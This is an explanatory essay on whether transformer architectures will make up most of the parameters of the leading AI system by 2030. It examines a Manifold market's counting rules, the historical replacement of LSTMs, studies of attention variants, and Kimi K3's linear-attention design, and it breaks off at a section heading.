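# Will transformers make up most of the parameters of the leading general AI system by 2030?

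## The question and how to count the parameters

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. Nearly all leading AI systems use it, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers have since proposed replacements for most parts of the design, and some of the strongest open models now keep the original attention mechanism in only a minority of their layers. Whether transformers will still hold most of the parameters of the leading general-purpose system at the end of 2029 depends partly on how the technology develops. It also depends on definitions, because two people can agree on every published number about a model and still disagree about how much of it is a transformer.

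### Parameters, tokens and layers

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The parameters stay fixed after training. The language model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

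A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens. For each token, the model stores a learned list of numbers called a vector. The length of this vector is the model's width, usually written d. In gpt-oss-120b, d is 2,880, so the table of vectors (the embedding table) has about 579 million parameters. A second table of the same size, at the output end of the network, turns the final vector into a score for every token that might come next. The software picks a token according to these scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

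A stack of layers sits between the two tables, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Through attention, the vector for the word "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. Each part adds its result to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next part.

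### Softmax attention and its cost

In the attention part, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what a position needs, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, defined the operation as

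Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains one similarity score for every pair of positions. Dividing by the square root of the key length dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for each position is the average of the values, weighted by that position's row. In models that generate text, a mask removes the scores of later positions, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and a fourth trained matrix combines their outputs.

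Attention computes one score for the first token of a text, two for the second, and so on, which makes about n²/2 scores for n tokens. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer of width d takes on the order of n²·d operations, against n·d² for a recurrent layer, the older kind that goes through a text in order and carries a memory along. They noted that attention takes less computation when n is smaller than d, which was usually true of the sentences that translation systems handled in 2017. In long texts, n can now be much larger than d. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) lists an attention width of 7,168 for this open-weight Chinese model and a maximum text length of about a million tokens.

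*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how much computation attention scores add in transformers of standard proportions. Multiplying a token's vectors by the trained weights takes a fixed amount of computation. Computing the scores and averages adds a fraction n/(12d) of that amount, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width. At a width of 8,192, the added computation equals the fixed amount at about 98,000 tokens and exceeds it in longer contexts. The paper lists no parameters for this added step. Attention's trained weights are in the four matrices applied before and after it.

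Memory is the other cost. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens whenever the model writes a new one, the software stores them in a KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes for a text of s tokens as

2 × L × n × h × s × w

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads in each, h the length of a single key or value, and w the bytes per stored number. The factor of two covers keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 GB, and one of a million tokens 328 GB, while the weights of the model itself take 140 GB. The hardware has to read the whole cache again for every new token.

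Developers can shrink the cache without giving up softmax attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form, needs 70 KB of cache per token, while Meta's larger LLaMA-3.1 405B needs 516 KB. Singh points out that such designs use less memory per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A parameter count should not include the KV cache, however large it becomes, because the cache holds data about the current text and none of it was set by training. This matters for the question because the pressure to replace softmax attention comes from the memory and computation it requires, which a parameter count does not measure.

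### Memory of a fixed size

The alternative is to stop keeping every earlier token and to carry a summary instead. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* gives the general form for state-space layers, a modern family of recurrent layers:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here h is the memory, x the input at step t and y the output. The matrix A determines how much of the old memory survives, B what the new token adds to it, and C what the layer reads out. The memory is the same size after ten tokens as after a million, so the computation for each new token stays constant and the total grows in proportion to the length of the text. With softmax attention, the memory and computation for each new token grow with the input, and generating n tokens takes on the order of n² operations (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024, *Repeat After Me*). A layer with a fixed-size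 memory must compress the earlier text, and it cannot look up a token that the summary has lost.

Linear attention arrives at a similar place by a different route. Softmax acts on the finished table of scores, so the computer has to build that table first. If a function φ acts on the queries and keys separately and takes the place of the softmax, the multiplication can proceed in either order:

(φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V = φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV)

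The bracket on the right is a small matrix whose size depends on the width of the layer, not the length of the text, and the layer can update it one token at a time. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) used this regrouping to make computation grow only linearly with the length of the text. It also rewrote the model as a recurrent neural network, but still called it a "linear transformer". The change need not add or remove any large matrices, since queries, keys and values still come from the same kind of projections.

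Many recent designs are hybrids that mix both kinds of layer. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model described in *Minima-KV* (2026), has 64 layers in 16 groups. Each group has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, followed by one layer of softmax attention. Only the 16 softmax layers need a cache that grows with the text, and at 128K tokens it takes up 8 GiB. If all 64 layers used softmax attention of the same shape, the cache would take up 32 GiB.

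### Where the weights are

The feed-forward part holds most of a transformer's weights. In the 2017 design, it multiplies each vector of length d by a matrix that makes it four times as long, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to length d. These two matrices have 4d² weights each, or 8d² in total. Attention has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights in total.

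A mixture of experts widens the gap. This design replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks four per token. The model therefore processes each token with only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters, called the active parameters. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, plus two that always run, and activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers like this design because the model can store more without becoming much more expensive to run.

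In OpenAI's breakdown of gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward parts hold 114.71 billion parameters, the two token tables 1.16 billion and attention 0.96 billion. OpenAI and others call the model a transformer even though attention accounts for only 0.8% of its parameters.

### The market's wording

The closest public version of the question is ThanhDo's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters ...?* (2025), a market on Manifold, where users bet play money on forecasts. Traders are betting on whether transformer-based large language models (LLMs) will make up at least 75% of the parameters of the most capable publicly known general-purpose AI system on 31 December 2029. They put the chance at 50%.

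To count as an LLM, a network must be trained mainly to predict the next token during pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, and its architecture must be "based primarily on transformers". A transformer that learns mainly by another method, such as filling in masked words, does not count.

The percentage is a share of what ThanhDo calls activation parameters, which are all the trainable weights the system loads into memory when it runs at full capability. The rules explicitly include every expert that could run on some input, so Kimi K3 would count as 2.8 trillion parameters. The term is easy to confuse with active parameters, of which Kimi K3 has 104 billion. Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't change the count, and databases or symbolic planners without trained weights aren't counted.

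The rules count all of a system's neural modules in the total, including those for vision and planning. If several LLM agents work together, all their weights count as LLM weights. A system in which an LLM steers another neural core, such as a physics simulator, fails the test if that core holds more than 25% of the weights. Today's extra modules are far too small to reach that share. The image encoder of Kimi K3, for example, has 401 million parameters, about 0.014% of the model.

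The rules also cover distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. An LLM distilled into Mamba or RWKV, two recurrent designs, does not count as a transformer, even if it was trained to imitate one. If such a model became the leading system, the question would resolve No.

The text is much less helpful on hybrids. Under its entry for "neuro-symbolic or hybrid systems", only neural parameters count, and the answer is No if LLMs hold less than 75% of them. This rule covers an LLM combined with something else, but not a single network like Qwen3.6-27B, which alternates softmax and linear layers. The answer for such a network depends on the word "primarily", which ThanhDo did not define.

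The rule on missing evidence may matter most. If nobody can establish the parameter count, the answer is No, because the burden of proof lies on Yes. However, ThanhDo placed this rule under the heading of leaked systems, and the definition of "publicly known" may exclude some systems whose parameter counts are undisclosed. It requires an open release, or a credible leak, with reproducible technical details such as a model card, parameter count, architecture or benchmark results. On one reading, a leading system whose developer publishes only benchmark scores qualifies as publicly known, and the answer is No because the parameter count is missing. On another, that system doesn't qualify, and the answer depends on the best system with published details, which would probably be an open-weight model. The choice between these readings determines how the market would treat a proprietary leader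 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose details are secret.

One commenter called the market "super unclear and ambiguous" and raised five points, some of which have answers in the text. The commenter asked whether the market compares modules inside a single system, and the 75% rule implies that it does. The commenter also correctly noted that ThanhDo defines a "backbone", the component that provides broad reasoning, but never uses the term, though this is harmless.

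Another of the five points was that YouTube's video recommender might have far more parameters than any LLM, since it would need the number of users times the number of videos times the length of a vector. But recommenders of this type usually store one vector per user and one per video, so the number of users should be added to the number of videos, not multiplied by it. The market also picks its system by performance across many domains, and a recommender would not lead that ranking.

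The commenter's example of Gemma 3, an open Google model, is better. The model combines a text transformer with an image transformer, which the commenter says learned to predict masked image tokens. On a strict reading, the image part counts as non-LLM even though it is a transformer. This makes little difference while image parts are as small as today's, but it could matter if a future system devoted a third of its weights to video.

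In the last and most fundamental objection, the commenter asked what "transformer-based" means if descendants of the transformer count. A model that uses FlashAttention is clearly still a transformer, because FlashAttention computes the same softmax attention faster and changes no weights. But transformers themselves add each part's output to its input, a technique from an earlier image-recognition design called ResNet, and nobody calls them "ResNet-based". Descent alone therefore cannot be the test, and the market has no other test for a network that keeps some parts of the transformer and replaces others.

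### Three quarters or a simple majority

"Most of the parameters" in ordinary English means more than half, so ThanhDo's 75% threshold is stricter. If a system combines an LLM of 2.8 trillion parameters with some other neural module, it fails the 75% threshold once the other module exceeds about 930 billion parameters, a third of the LLM's size. It would fail a majority threshold only if the other module were larger than the LLM.

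For a system that consists of one network, the threshold matters only if the counting rule allows a result between 50% and 75%.

### Three counting rules

The whole-model count includes all of a network's weights if the network as a whole is classified as a transformer, and none otherwise. The layer count includes only the weights in layers that use softmax attention, including those layers' feed-forward parts and experts. The component count includes only the weights of the softmax attention itself.

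For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 12 identical layers and a width of 768. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains GPT-2 step by step for newcomers.

- Attention has 4 × 768², or about 2.36 million weights per layer.
- The feed-forward part has 8 × 768², or about 4.72 million.
- All 12 layers together have about 85 million, of which attention holds 28 million.

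Attention therefore makes up exactly a third of the weights in the layers of any transformer with these proportions, whatever its width. The token tables and a small table for positions add another 39 million weights, and counting them lowers attention's share to 23%. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of their definition of model size. The tables make up only a small share of a large model, such as 1% of gpt-oss-120b.

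On the component count, neither GPT-2 nor the original 2017 model is mostly transformer. Half of the 2017 model's layers contain two attention parts instead of one, yet attention still holds only 43% of the weights in its layers. The share is much smaller in models with experts. If a layer has E experts of standard size, attention holds 4/(4 + 8E) of its weights, which is 6% for eight experts and 0.4% for 128. Counting only active parameters would raise the share in gpt-oss-120b from 0.8% to about 19%, still far from a majority. The component count is a poor reading of the question, because people who ask whether transformers will last cannot mean a rule that no ordinary transformer has ever passed.

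The other two rules give the same answer for ordinary transformers but different answers for hybrids. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers, of which 24 use softmax attention and 69 use a form of linear attention. If the layers are roughly equal in size, the layer count puts the transformer share of its parameters at about 26%. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) lists the model's architecture type as "Transformer" in its catalogue, so the whole-model count would put the share at 100%.

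| Model | Whole-model count | Layer count | Component count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% if classed as a transformer | about 26% | under 4% |

These figures exclude the token tables. The bound for Kimi K3 holds because attention runs on every token, so the attention weights must be among the 104 billion parameters active for each token.

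In gpt-oss-120b, every second layer limits its attention to a window of 128 tokens. It makes sense to count these layers as transformer layers, because they still score keys against queries and apply a softmax. If a layer had to attend to the entire text to count, gpt-oss-120b would be only about half transformer, and the share would also fall for many other undisputed transformers.

The whole-model count fits ThanhDo's text best, since the text first sets out whether a model is an LLM and then includes all of that model's weights. The share of layers could still matter because of the word "primarily". Suppose that 60% of a network's layers use softmax attention. Someone who takes "primarily" to mean a majority of layers would class the network as a transformer, count it at 100% and answer Yes. Applying the layer count directly would instead give about 60%, which is a majority but less than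 75%.

Two other Manifold questions address this gap. *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* depends on whether the best system will be recognizable as a slight modification of the LLMs of 2024, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever resolves it. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is more exact. A hybrid passes if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters in the layers that move information between tokens, and if the facts are unclear, the developer's own label decides. This rule excludes recurrence and state-space layers but counts linear attention as attention, so all 93 layers of Kimi K3 would pass. However, *Transformers are RNNs* showed in 2020 that linear attention can be written as a recurrent network, so whether a layer passes may depend on what it is called.

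## How the transformer replaced recurrent networks and outlasted its first challengers

The transformer replaced an earlier dominant design, long short-term memory (LSTM), and this is the one recent case that shows how long such a change can take. The LSTM, published in 1997, is a recurrent network with trained gates that control what its memory keeps, drops and passes on.

### Translation before and after 2017

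In 2016, Google's new translation system was among the most advanced uses of LSTMs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes eight LSTM layers that read the source sentence and eight more that wrote the translation. A small attention network connected the two stacks, so attention was already in use, but as an addition to a recurrent network. In human evaluations, the system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's previous one.

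Training the model was slow because an LSTM computes its memory at each word from its memory at the word before, so a computer cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Extra hardware could not remove this wait, so Wu and colleagues ran other parts of the training in parallel. They trained 12 copies of the model on different sentences and gave each layer its own GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The second layer could then work on the first word while the first layer moved on to the second word.

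Because of this arrangement, the team used only one layer that reads the sentence in both directions. Such a layer gives later layers more context, but the next layer can't start until both passes are complete. Even with only one such layer, the English–French model took about six days to train on 96 GPUs.

A transformer layer can process all positions of a training text at once because the whole text is available from the start and a mask hides later tokens from each position. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a recurrent layer needs on the order of n consecutive steps to process n tokens, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Attention also carries information between distant words in one step instead of up to n, which makes long-range connections easier to learn. Transformers still write new text one token at a time.

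Vaswani and colleagues compared the designs by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human translations, and by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Operations, German | Operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, one model | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's LSTM system, eight models combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
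| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big size | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On French, the big transformer beat the eight combined LSTM models with about a fiftieth of the computation, but the base transformer lost to the LSTM system. On German, the big transformer needed as much computation as a single LSTM model but translated better. Training the big transformer took three and a half days on eight GPUs. A year later, according to *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), 16 machines trained a big transformer for English–German in 85 minutes, and it scored 29.3 BLEU.

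### From translation to GPT-3

The transformer spread to other language tasks in 2018. In June, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained it first on a large body of unlabelled text, then briefly on each task. OpenAI described this as an extension of two earlier projects that had pre-trained LSTMs in much the same way. The training method therefore came from work on recurrent networks, and a successor to the transformer could use today's methods just as easily.

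In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported in *BERT* that a transformer from Google had achieved the best results to date on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, an improvement of 7.7 points. BERT learned by filling in masked words, so it would not count as an LLM under ThanhDo's rules.

LSTMs remained in use for a time after the transformer appeared. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (October 2019), which sets standard tasks for comparing the speed of training hardware, still included Google's LSTM translation system. It was the only recurrent network in the set, included to represent other applications of such networks even though it translated less accurately than the transformer.

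In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTM and transformer language models with equal numbers of parameters. They trained both on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. The LSTMs' fixed-size memory could explain this, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

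GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called it the largest known dense language model (one without experts), more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

### How long the change took

The transformer led translation benchmarks as soon as it appeared in June 2017. It took 16 months to lead across a broad range of language tasks, with BERT, and 35 months to reach GPT-3. Just under 37 months remain between early December 2026 and the end of 2029. A new design published now and developed at the same pace would reach its equivalent of GPT-3 in November 2029. The precedent therefore does not rule out a replacement that nobody has published yet, but that replacement could take only about two months longer than the transformer did.

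Replacing the transformer could be faster or slower than replacing the LSTM was. Linear attention and state-space layers have been public for years and already run in large models, so a successor built from them would have a head start. But the LSTM was easy to overtake. A team with eight GPUs could beat the best translation system in the world, whereas a challenger now has to beat models with trillions of parameters. It also has to keep its advantage as it grows, which the early challengers had trouble doing.

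### Why cheaper attention did not catch on

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published dozens of methods for making attention more efficient on long texts. In Longformer and BigBird, most tokens attend only to their neighbours and a few selected positions. Linformer compresses the keys and values of the whole text into a fixed number of summaries. Performer uses a form of linear attention that approximates the softmax. Transformer-XL carries a memory from one stretch of text to the next.

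None of these displaced standard attention in the leading general-purpose models, although local windows survive alongside it, as in gpt-oss-120b.

One reason is that replacing softmax attention would have saved little computation. GPT-3 had a width (d) of 12,288 and handled at most 2,048 tokens (n). By the formula n/(12d), computing attention scores over that whole window adds only about 1.4% to the computation that the weights require. Eliminating it would have cut the total by little more than 1%, and any loss of quality would have outweighed that saving. Kaplan and colleagues left this computation out of their estimates because it was so small in the models they studied. When developers wanted to process longer texts, they could speed up softmax attention with FlashAttention, published in 2022, instead of replacing it.

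### Did the modifications work at all?

Papers that propose a new design usually report that it beats the standard transformer. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 such proposals in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt each one in the same software, kept either its parameter count or its computation close to that of a standard 223-million-parameter transformer, and trained nearly all of them with the same settings. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better, and its performance on summarization, question answering, language understanding and translation.

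Most of the modifications did not help. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward part, or changes that added parameters or computation, such as mixture of experts. The activation function SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Neither SwiGLU nor mixture of experts replaces softmax attention, so a model with both would still count as 100% transformer by layers.

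Designs that removed the comparison of queries and keys did clearly worse. Two kinds of convolution, which mix each token with its neighbours by a learned pattern, had losses of 1.989 and 2.047. Versions of the Synthesizer, which produces its attention weights without comparing tokens with each other, had losses between 1.962 and 2.009. When Narang and colleagues added the Synthesizer's weights to ordinary attention, the loss fell to between 1.828 and 1.842, about the same as the standard model's.

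The settings may have favored the standard transformer, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one weak design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the original configuration, and the best still fell short of the standard model. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

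Still, several of the successful modifications came from the same software that the study used, and one of the transformer's inventors had created that software's version of it. Some of the standard model's advantage may therefore come from years of adjustment that the alternatives did not receive. The training texts were also at most 512 tokens long, so the study could not measure the main benefit of methods designed for long texts.

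Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested whether a design's advantage at one size persists at another. They trained over 100 models of ten designs and fitted a line to each design's results to measure how quickly it improved with computation. The standard transformer had the steepest pre-training slope, 0.54, compared with 0.25 for Performer. Between about 220 million and 740 million parameters, the transformer's loss fell by 8.4% and Performer's by 2.7%. Rankings also changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

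Tay and colleagues advised caution about using a design that changes attention drastically for an expensive training run. This was sensible advice in 2022, but the study is weaker evidence about 2029 because its only linear-attention model was Performer, an early form, and the largest version tested had 739 million parameters.

A low slope in this study did not predict failure either. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope of 0.23, lower than Performer's, but mixture of experts later became standard in large open models. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled up the largest Switch model badly.

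*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for smaller changes. It compared 19 newer modifications with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two were reliably better after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

Some of the failures were hard to see in the loss. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which weighs each earlier token independently of the others, the loss rose by only 2.4% but average accuracy on 12 tests dropped by 16 percentage points. They deliberately left out linear attention and state-space layers, the designs most likely to replace softmax attention.

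### The hardware lottery

The transformer may also have won partly because it suited the available chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea succeeded because it fit existing hardware and software, not because it was better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but the processors of the time were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, which were originally made for graphics and video games. In 2012, Google needed 16,000 processor cores for a network that classified cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

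Hooker argued that specialized chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a proposed design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and the investment pays off only if the chip is used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore optimize for model designs that already have customers. If a successor to the transformer needed a new kind of chip, developing the chip alone could take most of the time left before the end of 2029.

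The transformer fits this argument well. Vaswani and colleagues used dot products to compare queries and keys. An older method needed a similar amount of computation in theory, but they noted that dot products were much faster in practice because they could use highly optimized matrix multiplication code. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimized for transformers could now lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. Text diffusion is a weak example, since most text diffusion models are themselves transformers.

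Hardware does not fully explain the transformer's success. When Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers at equal parameter counts rather than equal training times, the LSTMs still did worse on tokens later in the context. Hooker also acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

The argument also supports softmax attention less than it first seems to. Today's chips favour large matrix multiplications, which also make up most of the computation in feed-forward layers and can make up most of it in linear attention. A successor that uses the same operations would not need new chips. Researchers can also influence what chip makers build and write algorithms for chips that are not yet on sale, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. But chips take so long to develop that this could help before 2030 only if work on them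 starts very soon.

Recurrent and linear designs have become much more competitive since these early contests. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than transformers with the same amount of computation, in tests of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in most of its layers.

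## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model with mostly linear attention

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model and one of the four highest-ranked models of any kind. Three quarters of its layers use linear attention. That choice would have been surprising in 2022, when Tay and colleagues found that the linear-attention model Performer improved slowly as it got larger. Researchers have since developed better rules for updating the memory in linear layers, and Moonshot tested those rules in a smaller model before using them in K3.

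### A matrix as memory

A linear-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, just as softmax attention does. It then multiplies the key and the value into a matrix, which it adds to a running total S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

In K3, keys and values have 128 numbers each, so S has 128 rows and 128 columns. The entry in row i and column j of the new matrix is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by the current query:

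oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The output is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query.

The matrix has 16,384 numbers however long the text is, and it holds only sums, not individual keys and values. The layer can separate two stored values cleanly only if their keys are perpendicular, meaning that their dot product is zero. A 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so in a text of more than 128 tokens some keys must overlap. A query that matches one of these keys also retrieves part of what the layer stored under the keys that overlap with it.

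A second weakness of plain linear attention is that it never removes anything. Suppose keys have two numbers instead of 128 and values have only one, so S is a column of two numbers. The layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0, 1). S is now (5, 10), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. The text later corrects the first value to 2, and the layer stores 2 under (1, 0). S becomes (7, 10), and the same query returns 7, the sum of the outdated value and the correct one.

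### The delta rule and Kimi Delta Attention

The delta rule fixes this by having the layer look before it writes. The layer first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The layer computes the write strength βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the example, the memory returns 5 for the key (1, 0) and the new value is 2, so the difference is −3. With a write strength of 1, S becomes (2, 10) and the query (1, 0) returns 2. With a write strength of 0.5, the same query would return 3.5, halfway between the old value and the new one.

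Each of these writes amounts to one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, applied to the memory S as the model processes text. Like a KV cache, S holds data about the current text, so it doesn't count as parameters.

A layer that only corrects its memory still keeps every fact that the text never mentions again, so a long text fills S with outdated material. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Qwen3.6-27B, multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each correction, which makes all old contents fade at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, gives each row of the matrix its own rate. A row corresponds to one of the 128 numbers in a key, also called a channel. *Kimi K3* gives the full update as

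Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

αₜ is a list of 128 retention rates, which the layer recomputes for every token. Diag(αₜ) fades the old memory by multiplying each row by its rate. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory as it is, and the term subtracted from I removes what the faded memory returns for the current key, in proportion to βₜ. The last term writes the new value.

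In the same example, suppose S is (2, 10) and the second channel holds something no longer relevant to the text. The next token has retention rates of about 1 and 0.1, the key (0.6, 0.8), the value 7 and a write strength of 1.

- Fading turns (2, 10) into (2, 1).
- Reading with the new key returns 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 5 less than the new value.
- Writing adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so S becomes (5, 5).

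The new key now correctly returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Gated DeltaNet has a single fading rate, so it would have had to keep the useless 10 or lose most of the useful 2. But the query (1, 0) now returns 5 instead of 2, because (1, 0) overlaps with the new key (0.6, 0.8). Better rules for fading and correcting reduce this interference but don't remove it, which is why Moonshot kept some softmax layers.

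KDA also avoids much of the waiting that made LSTMs slow to train. The memory still changes from token to token, but each update only multiplies and adds matrices, so the software can combine the updates for a block of tokens. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's software for K3 uses blocks of 16 tokens, which cuts the number of consecutive steps for a million-token text from a million to 62,500. The work inside the blocks consists of the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best.

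Moonshot even changed KDA's mathematics to suit GPUs. In K3, no channel can lose more than about 99.3% of its contents at a single token. This limit keeps the numbers in a range where the GPU's matrix units can handle every part of a block, which they could not do with the earlier version of KDA. Hooker's account of the hardware lottery would predict this kind of adaptation.

### The matched comparison of 2025

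Moonshot first used KDA in Kimi Linear, an open-weight model from October 2025 with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The paper *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a hybrid had for the first time beaten full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards successful answers.

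For the main comparison, they trained three models of this size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Every layer of the first model used multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that DeepSeek developed to compress the cache. The other two had three linear layers for every MLA layer, with Gated DeltaNet in one model and KDA in the other. The table gives some of the scores in *Kimi Linear*, all from before instruction tuning except those on long texts.

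| Test | All softmax | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH, mathematics | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER, long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2, long texts | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of all long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid did best overall, but not "across all evaluated tasks", despite the abstract's claim. It tied with the softmax model on MATH and lost to it on LongBench v2. After instruction tuning, it also lost on EvalPlus and on LiveBench, a general test. Many of the differences are a point or less, too small to mean much with only one model of each kind.

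The results on long texts are the most informative, since a fixed-size memory should struggle there. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind full attention, while the KDA hybrid moved ahead, partly because of KDA but also because of how Kimi Linear handles the positions of tokens. It gives its softmax layers no information about position, because the KDA layers already convey order through earlier writes having faded more than recent ones. When the team added RoPE, the usual method of marking positions by rotating queries and keys, the average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the all-softmax model.

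In a separate comparison at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, the team searched for the best training settings for the softmax models and reused those settings for the hybrids. This may have favored the softmax models, whereas researchers proposing a new design often tune the old one too little. The hybrids still needed less computation to reach the same loss.

Other groups have since found KDA useful too. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their extended version of KDA beat a transformer and several other linear designs, and ordinary KDA did about as well as the extended version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another hybrid, compares KDA directly with its predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. It reports that switching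 to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. This comparison doesn't show whether KDA is better than softmax attention.

### Why three linear layers for each softmax layer

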